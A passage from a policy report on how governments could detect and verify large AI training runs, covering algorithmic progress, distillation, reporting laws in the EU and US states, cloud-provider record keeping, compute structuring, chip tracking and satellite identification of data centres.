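| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 4,100 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that 43 H100-hours could do what once took 10^25 FLOP. A rate like that presumably cannot last for three years. The Epoch AI review expresses a similar doubt about its own best guess. At ten times a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would give a millionfold gain, but the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain it.

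He offers two explanations, with different consequences for tracking. One is that much of the gain comes from better data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages and now use heavily processed text, including text that other models wrote for training. A small operator who gets hold of such data can benefit almost at once.

The other explanation is that some improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this with ablation experiments, removing one innovation at a time and measuring the loss. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the innovations Gundlach's team tested accounted for less than a factor of ten of that gain, and the team estimated that others from the literature accounted for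 less than another factor of ten.

Much of the rest depends on scale. The design behind nearly all current language models was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most progress is like this, small operators gain much less from it than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusions about modern runs extrapolate the results across five further orders of magnitude.

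So nobody can say how fast a fixed threshold goes out of date. There is much less dispute that it does, because even at the lowest rate in the table it is four times too high after three years.

### Building on compute already spent

A developer can ask a strong model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. The new model gains some of the strong model's ability, and the developer avoids repeating the training that produced it.

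In the best-known recent case, Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these may have given MiniMax as much as 100 billion tokens of training text. The accusation comes from a competitor, so it deserves some caution. If the volume is anywhere near right, it was more than enough for distillation, because Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, at only about 4 billion tokens.

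Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes very little computing:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/13,000 of the EU threshold, or roughly 720 H100-hours at 30% utilisation. The resulting model can still perform well. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, distilled from R1, scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. On a harder set of science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

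Almost all the computation behind such a student took place in earlier runs. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student also starts from pre-trained weights, which take a lot of computation to produce. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 72 billion parameters. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the computation behind the starting weights would count but R1's training would not. On its own, the last step, which teaches the student to reason, is too small for a verifier to notice.

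Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on existing weights raise the same problem, even though they don't need a teacher model. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its earlier V3 model. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counts the two as a single model because post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track. It acknowledges that some may matter in their own right.

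Distillation can save an operator only a limited amount of computing. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, it cuts the computing needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Very small students lose a lot of ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got only 33.8% on the science questions. Some distilled models do well on popular tests and poorly elsewhere, and a student that needs to reason well in many settings probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. A developer can also keep its best model from the public so that outsiders can't distil it.

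Rules aimed at the most capable models can therefore survive distillation fairly well, since a distilled model is usually less capable than the original. Distillation is a bigger problem for rules meant to stop one narrow ability from spreading, because Epoch AI expects much larger savings there.

Distillation can leave traces on the service that hosts the teacher model. Thirteen million exchanges passed through Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic could notice a training effort that no survey of data centres would have picked up. This works only while the teacher's owner controls access. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run that model privately and collect its answers unobserved.

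### More models above the line

Better methods are a reason to lower compute thresholds over time, but growth in the number of very large runs is a reason to raise them. Using more than 10^25 FLOP made a model stand out when only GPT-4 and a few others had done so, but this is becoming less true as more models cross that line.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed fixed thresholds. They start from the total computing available for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divide this amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically took about 90% of the training compute. A thousand simulations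 with varying inputs give the following cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI similarly forecast a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts used the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement adds little confidence.

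When Kumar and Manning applied their forecasting method to 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside their intervals. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Epoch AI has since identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Its list ends with models from about May 2025, so the count reached the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year about seven months early. Above 10^26 FLOP, the list has only Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4. It ends too early to settle whether the forecast of seven such models by the end of 2025 was right, or to test the forecast for 2026.

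Even the count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI rates its evidence as high-precision for nine, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it has to infer training compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Data on the training compute of closed frontier models have also become scarcer since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's long-run trend is fivefold growth in training compute a year, so a larger run should have appeared by then. Either growth has slowed, or developers have carried out larger runs without disclosing their size.

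Regulators could keep the number of covered models from growing by using a moving threshold, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Kumar and Manning expect this to catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That workload would be manageable, but setting the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, and developers have stopped publishing that.

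A moving threshold also quickly stops covering models with any particular capability. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the threshold does too. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third over that year, a developer could match a model that was exactly at the old threshold using one-fifteenth of the compute set by the new one.

### Training spread over several sites

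Until recently, observers could assume that a large run happened in one place. To train a model on thousands of chips, developers give each group of chips a different batch of text. Each group calculates how its batch would change the model's weights, and the groups then combine their results so that every copy of the model starts the next step with the same weights. One full set of changes is as large as the weights, about 810 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. If one group is late, the others have to wait.

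Short, direct cables keep delays low within a data centre, but delays grow over longer distances. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that every extra connection adds a fixed delay, that light in a fibre-optic cable travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and that a cable can carry a limited amount of data at once. He thinks these limits make it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

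Developers with several data centres can lay more fibre between them. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies for this purpose, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers can also have the sites exchange data less often, as in DiLoCo and similar methods. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for many steps, then the sites combine their accumulated changes and continue from the merged model. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic between sites about a hundredfold.

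The drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, so the same amount of computing produces a somewhat worse model, or an equally good one takes longer to train. Transformer found the loss hard to estimate, but infers that it must be substantial because companies keep trying to build giant data centres even though they struggle to find enough electricity for them in one place.

The largest DiLoCo run reported in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* trained a model with 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The article dates from early 2025, so the record may now be higher. Frontier developers have done much larger runs across several clusters. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres, though it is not clear how many or how far apart. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*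 gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as further examples, both of which probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. Google and OpenAI may not have used a method like DiLoCo, since fast cables can also keep separate clusters synchronised.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because chips generating attempts at a task can work independently for long stretches and need new weights only occasionally. Erdil cautions that researchers understand this kind of training less well than pre-training. If it can be spread out this easily, it will be harder to recognise, both because the work is split across sites and because a site that only generates attempts runs only inference.

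Small sites could weaken rules that depend on the size of a cluster, such as a duty to register large ones. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that this worry is overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a frontier model, even across all their sites, so a government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. The individual sites would still be large, the cables between them would require conspicuous construction work, and cloud providers know who is renting a lot of capacity. The argument is persuasive for the very largest runs, but weaker for models that better methods or distillation have brought within reach of many more companies.

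For now, developers are still concentrating their chips, because chips at a single site waste less time on communication, so the same money buys more training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, over 90 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Data centres like these take about two years to build and are impossible to hide.

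However, a run that is large by legal standards can be very short in such a building. At the 40% utilisation Meta achieved, all of Colossus 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five hours. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent part of the site, so knowing who owns it is not enough to identify whose run it is.

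## Reporting duties for developers and cloud providers

The developer of a training run knows how large it is, and the owner of a rented data centre knows who is paying for the chips. Reporting laws require one or the other to tell a government. These reports are much more useful for tracking if they arrive before the run starts, when a regulator can still ask for changes, than at the model's release, when the regulator can only deal with a model that already exists.

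### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closest to creating a federal register of large training runs in the United States. Companies had to tell the government about ongoing and planned training of models above 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would have about 100,000 H100s and, at 40% utilisation, would take 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Meta's cluster of 24,000 chips was far below the cluster threshold, and its training run for Llama 3.1 405B was below the training threshold.

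According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the order also called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. These requirements did not cover American customers, who still had their own reporting duties.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the binding duties in the United States now come from individual states. Unlike the order, none of the state laws requires advance notice of each large training run.

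### Europe's two-week notice

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

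Developers of general-purpose models of any size must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. The documentation covers the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The public sees much less, mainly a list of the models classified as carrying systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

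The two weeks start when the developer knows that it will cross the threshold, so a lot depends on when that is. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published an external study of the question by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. Developers say little about how they plan their runs, so the study infers the stages partly from the fact that nobody commits this much money without planning:

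| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough design and the most compute it could use |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips set aside |
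| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual utilisation and first compute figures |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The exact total |

Erben and colleagues recommend treating the fourth stage as the moment of knowledge, because the developer can then estimate the total computation with high confidence but has not yet used most of it. Elsewhere in the study, they put this moment one to three or three to four weeks before training, so the timing is a rough guess. They also recommend that developers report again when training ends and when the model is final.

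Whether the Commission is notified in time depends on the speed of the run. If a developer becomes certain one week before training starts that the run will cross the threshold, and takes the full two weeks allowed to notify the Commission, the notice arrives on the seventh day of the run. By then, Meta's 16,384 chips would have completed about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of the threshold. The far larger Colossus 2 could have passed the threshold on the first day and already finished the run.

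A developer that keeps updating one model for years accumulates computation gradually, so it may also have no single moment of commitment. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the notice to the decision to adopt a training plan that will cross the threshold within a set period. Where one company further trains another's model, they would require notice once the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. That would cover a developer who starts from published weights, provided it knows how much computation was used to train them.

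They also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The higher threshold would make the workload more manageable, but better training methods would let more capable models fall below it every year.

### Three state laws that ask little about training

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law than the original was, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties begin a year later. It passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on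 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill also required compute costs above $100 million, but that the final version follows California's definition. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

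Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. California and New York require identical transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Illinois's version is very similar.

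Illinois does not require the transparency report to state how much computation or how many chips the developer used, or when training took place. The law applies only above 10^26 FLOP, but the developer never has to publish the figure, so a reader of the report learns at most that the total exceeded that threshold.

Tying reports to deployment also does little to help track training runs. In Illinois, a model is deployed when it is made available to a third party, and access for research or evaluation does not count. A developer can therefore finish a run, use the model internally for months and publish nothing about it.

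Confidential reports partly fill this gap. Large developers in California and Illinois must send a state agency summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI had a working version of GPT-6 Astra for at least 27 days before its release, so a similar model's period of internal-only use could begin and end between two summaries. The summaries also cover risk and do not have to describe the training run.

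New York and Illinois go further by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is the only state duty that can apply before training begins. In New York, the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, for private companies, ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois requires much the same information. MultiState reports that New York requires developers to renew the statement every two years, while Illinois requires renewal every year, or sooner if the information changes.

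The statement registers only the company, though, so a developer that has filed one can start more training runs without telling the state. A company that trains its model in Tennessee may have no obligations in Illinois until it deploys or operates the model there.

These registers could become more useful if they included the size and dates of planned runs. The Illinois agency may decide what information the statement must contain, and New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules, so either might be able to ask for these details without a new statute. A developer could challenge such a demand as going beyond the law's purpose.

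The three laws also require incident reports, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California, with shorter deadlines for imminent danger. A regulator might learn of a training run this way if something went badly wrong. But read literally, the Illinois act counts a model as a frontier model only after it has used more than 10^26 operations, so an incident halfway through training might not count. The act encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

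From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own published safety framework, and may see all material reasonably needed for this check. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on site and take no copies. The auditor might well see records of training runs, but the audit report does not have to list the runs or confirm their size.

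Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. BillTrack50 lists the same two maximums for New York, and California's limit is $1 million per violation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, which costs $140 million to $280 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu mostly assumed. A first fine would add less than 1% to that cost, so damage to the company's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

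| Law | Trigger | First report about a particular model | Who receives it | Maximum fine | Can the run finish first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing it will cross the line | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the run is short |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | At deployment | Public | $1 million per violation | Yes |
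| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | At deployment | Public | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | At deployment | Public | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |

### Checking a developer's figures

A developer can break the European rules by understating a run's compute or by not reporting the run. To catch understatement, Erben and colleagues would require every developer to calculate its training compute twice, once from parameters and tokens and once from chips and time. They treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between the totals as evidence of non-compliance. This is much more lenient than the 30% accuracy the Commission asks for, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a much stricter test would wrongly flag some honest developers.

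A larger problem is that both figures come from the same company. A developer who reports only half the tokens and half the chip-hours gets two false totals that agree. The study acknowledges that comparing such figures cannot expose well-prepared fraud.

Electricity use gives a third estimate. Epoch AI allows 1,450 watts for each installed H100, so Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would have used about 45 gigawatt-hours. A developer who declared half of those hours would have to explain the other 22 gigawatt-hours or falsify the electricity figure too. The check is much stronger if the regulator can get that figure from the electricity supplier, although a bill for a whole data centre also includes everything else that ran there.

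The study also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. This doesn't require access to the developer's records and can also help find undeclared runs. However, distilled models show the same pattern even when nobody has falsified anything, so a surprisingly high score is a reason to ask questions but only weak evidence of a violation.

To find a run that a developer never declared, regulators need some idea of who could have carried it out. They could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using company announcements, mandatory disclosures and reports of large chip sales. They could also protect employees who report violations, which EU law already does to some extent. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider is the obvious one to ask.

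### Cloud providers as record keepers

Governments already use private companies to collect information about customers. Banks verify identities and keep records to prevent money laundering, and airlines check passengers. Heim and colleagues propose a similar role for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would keep records of large customers and their use of chips, check some of what those customers tell the government, and in serious cases refuse them service.

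The first step is customer identification, usually called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out such a scheme for the United States. Providers must find out who is actually behind each account, because one developer could otherwise rent chips through several companies and appear to be several small customers. Providers already have some defences against customers who open multiple accounts to get around their terms of service.

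The second step is a record of use, much of which providers need for billing anyway. A bill shows what hardware a customer reserved and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At full speed in the 16-bit format, those chips could perform:

7.2 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At a utilisation of 30 to 50%, the total would be between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10^25, a range that spans the European threshold. At 10%, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, it would be only 2.6 × 10^24. The bill gives a useful upper limit, but it isn't enough to determine whether the customer exceeded the threshold. It also doesn't show whether the customer trained anything, since renting chips to answer users' questions costs the same.

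Many providers also collect data to keep their equipment running, such as traffic between servers and how busy the chips are. Heim and colleagues think this data would probably be enough to recognise some kinds of workload and estimate their size. It would not show which data the customer trained on or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test. To check those things, a provider would need to see the customer's code and data, or offer special hardware that can prove such facts without exposing the code or data.

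A provider's records are most valuable when it has no stake in the customer's success. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so it would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use too. This would stop companies from avoiding the duties by training in-house, but the regulator would still depend on what the company reports about itself.

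None of the four laws in the table requires cloud providers to report their customers' training runs. Erben and colleagues considered it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission authority to demand providers' data or impose customer identification. They also noted that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments, especially the United States. As a modest alternative, developers could voluntarily ask their providers for records to support their own reports. This would help honest developers prove their figures but would not expose dishonest ones, who would not request the records.

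### Runs split between providers

A large run can go undetected even if every provider keeps perfect records. A developer could divide a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP into four consecutive jobs of 9.5 × 10^24 and rent chips from a different provider for each, copying the partly trained weights from one provider to the next. The European threshold applies to the total, so the developer's legal duty would not change, but each provider would see only a job below 10^25 FLOP.

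Splitting a training run among providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold is known as compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a large bank deposit to avoid a report. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to find customers who buy computing from several companies at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that training methods with less communication between sites increase the risk, because the parts can run at the same time in different places. Providers also need to record jobs well below the legal threshold, since a provider that records only jobs above 10^25 operations would have no records of the smaller parts to share.

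Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that pooled records would probably expose a training run that has been divided into smaller jobs. In the first of two stages, each provider compares a job with limits on its total operations, its speed and the data rate between servers. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, so that the pieces of a divided run remain visible.

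The second stage covers everything a customer has run, adding up consecutive jobs as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or average speed is too high, the customer is inspected. Dividing a run into consecutive jobs therefore doesn't help the developer. Seferis and Fist reason that disguising the run doesn't help much either, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs.

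The method would also flag many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit set so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For 10^26 operations over three years, that is about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. Any company renting that many chips could trigger an inspection, even if it only used them to run a chatbot or forecast the weather. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, and they expect inspections to be affordable because few companies can pay for frontier training. But far more companies can afford a thousand chips, so the method would produce a long list of large customers, and the regulator would still need a reliable way to tell training from other work.

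The argument also depends on fewer than about ten providers being able to host a frontier run, and on all of them identifying their customers and pooling their records, either with each other or through a regulator. Seferis and Fist say this is only partly in place and consider the main obstacle political. A developer can bring the visible total of its run below the limit by placing enough of the run with a large provider that does not take part, or by renting through companies that nobody has linked to it.

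For jobs running at the same time, detection also depends on the sites exchanging enough data for the providers to notice. Ordinary training easily produces that much traffic. The low-communication experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss cut traffic about 500-fold, but they used small models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave noticeable traffic for a frontier model, and that the traffic's regular timing would reveal the training.

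Seferis and Fist's method fails if the sites can work almost independently. A developer might train several specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end. Researchers have tried this at small scale, but Seferis and Fist knew of no frontier model made that way. Reinforcement learning may be a more immediate problem because it needs less contact between sites. Their analysis deals mainly with pre-training and does not test it.

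### Who gets to see the pooled records

Pooling records would reveal commercially sensitive facts about customers who have done nothing wrong. If a developer suddenly triples the number of chips it rents, that suggests a new model is on the way, and a long gap in rentals might suggest trouble. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers. This would give little protection to the largest developers. Every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, and so few companies rent chips on that scale that anyone who follows the industry could guess who they were.

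Competition makes this worse, since cloud providers often develop AI themselves or own part of a company that does. SpaceXAI, for example, will inevitably learn something about how its competitor Anthropic uses the chips it rents at Colossus 2. If providers shared their records with each other, SpaceXAI could also learn what Anthropic was doing at Amazon and Google. Sending the records only to a regulator would avoid much of this, but it would create a single database that would be extremely valuable to a thief.

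Heim and colleagues expect the duties to have a limited effect on competition, because they would cover only very large providers and customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That addresses the worry about burdening small companies, but not the worry about rivals seeing each other's plans. They are more concerned about international trade, because foreign governments might stop buying from American cloud companies that report to Washington, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules. A scheme that only one country adopts could therefore fail to track the customers it was meant to cover.

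## Finding the chips and the data centres

Reporting requirements only provide information about companies that comply with them or rent chips from someone who keeps records. To learn about other companies, a verifier has to find the hardware, either by tracking chips from the factory or by looking for the data centres that house them.

### Following a chip from the factory

The basic method is a stocktake:

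missing chips = chips made − chips found in data centres − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed

A count of AI chips starts with the factory's figures, and even those need checking. Chipmakers cut AI chips from silicon wafers, roughly 60 H100-sized chips to a wafer, and some of the chips don't work. If a factory reports that 65% work when the true share is 70%, three working chips per wafer can leave the factory unrecorded, or 300,000 chips over 100,000 wafers.

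Verifiers could also count chips by tracking high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor. Few companies make it, and the leading AI chips require it. A factory that received 8 million gigabytes could equip at most 100,000 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. Epoch AI identifies this memory as Huawei's main constraint until about 2028, so a verifier could estimate Huawei's maximum output without entering its factories, as long as no memory was being smuggled in.

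The chips go from the factory to a company that builds them into servers, and then to a buyer, often through a distributor. Each sale produces an invoice and a list of serial numbers, and each border crossing produces a customs declaration. Once the buyer has installed the servers, someone can match the serial numbers to the racks. Chips are easiest to lose track of at resale, because the manufacturer is no longer involved. They can also go missing at retirement. If owners can write off chips without proof, they can report working chips as scrap, so the verifier needs to see the dead chips or their remains.

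*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a US-Chinese agreement that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would make most of these steps legal requirements. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the plan, lists the requirements. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections, and buyers would need government permission to resell chips. The post compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, and points out that there are fewer chip factories to watch. It also reports that the Trump administration enacted some related rules in January 2026, when it allowed the sale of certain chips to China. For example, chipmakers have to verify their customers' identities, and an outside laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared.

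A stocktake can reveal that chips are missing without showing where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but a gap like this could also come from chips in storage or from poor records. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

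In the second case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. According to the indictment, the intermediary couldn't have stored or used the servers it was buying. Anyone who compared its purchases with its data-centre space would have noticed the mismatch, though every invoice might have looked normal.

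An inventory of chips also needs a starting count, which is hard to establish because millions were sold before anyone proposed tracking them all, and some are already where they shouldn't be.

### How many chips have been smuggled

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

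Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions of exported chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen.

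| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted exports | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale within China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The export figure depends mostly on a guess about the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, which it chose partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. The true total would be ten times the detected amount if the rate were 10%, but only a quarter more than the detected amount if it were 80%.

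The estimate from ChinaTalk, a news and analysis outlet, is lower, at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but its range overlaps widely with Epoch AI's. This overlap is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from the same source.

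For a verifier, the uncertainty in the estimate of existing chips matters more than the median. If that estimate could be off by a million H100-equivalents, a country or company could hide a very large stock even if verifiers perfectly recorded every chip made from now on.

### Looking for the buildings

Chips that have dropped out of the records still need electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find large AI data centres from public sources. They look for locations in news reports, company announcements and social media, then search satellite images of those areas. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there and identified the buildings on it as Amazon's because they resembled the company's site in Indiana.

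Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images taken every few days are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting the fans requires sharper commercial images, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

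Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the capacity for the computing hardware alone, and the overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google site in Omaha, its researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

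Few estimates are likely to come that close. In other cases where Epoch AI had a figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure, but the researchers had tuned the model to those same figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates depend heavily on the type of cooling. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

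Permits help to catch such mistakes. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number and size of the generators, the owner and a site plan. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. Thermal images from drones can show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI had six estimates, between 139 and 190 megawatts, for the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and settled on 147.

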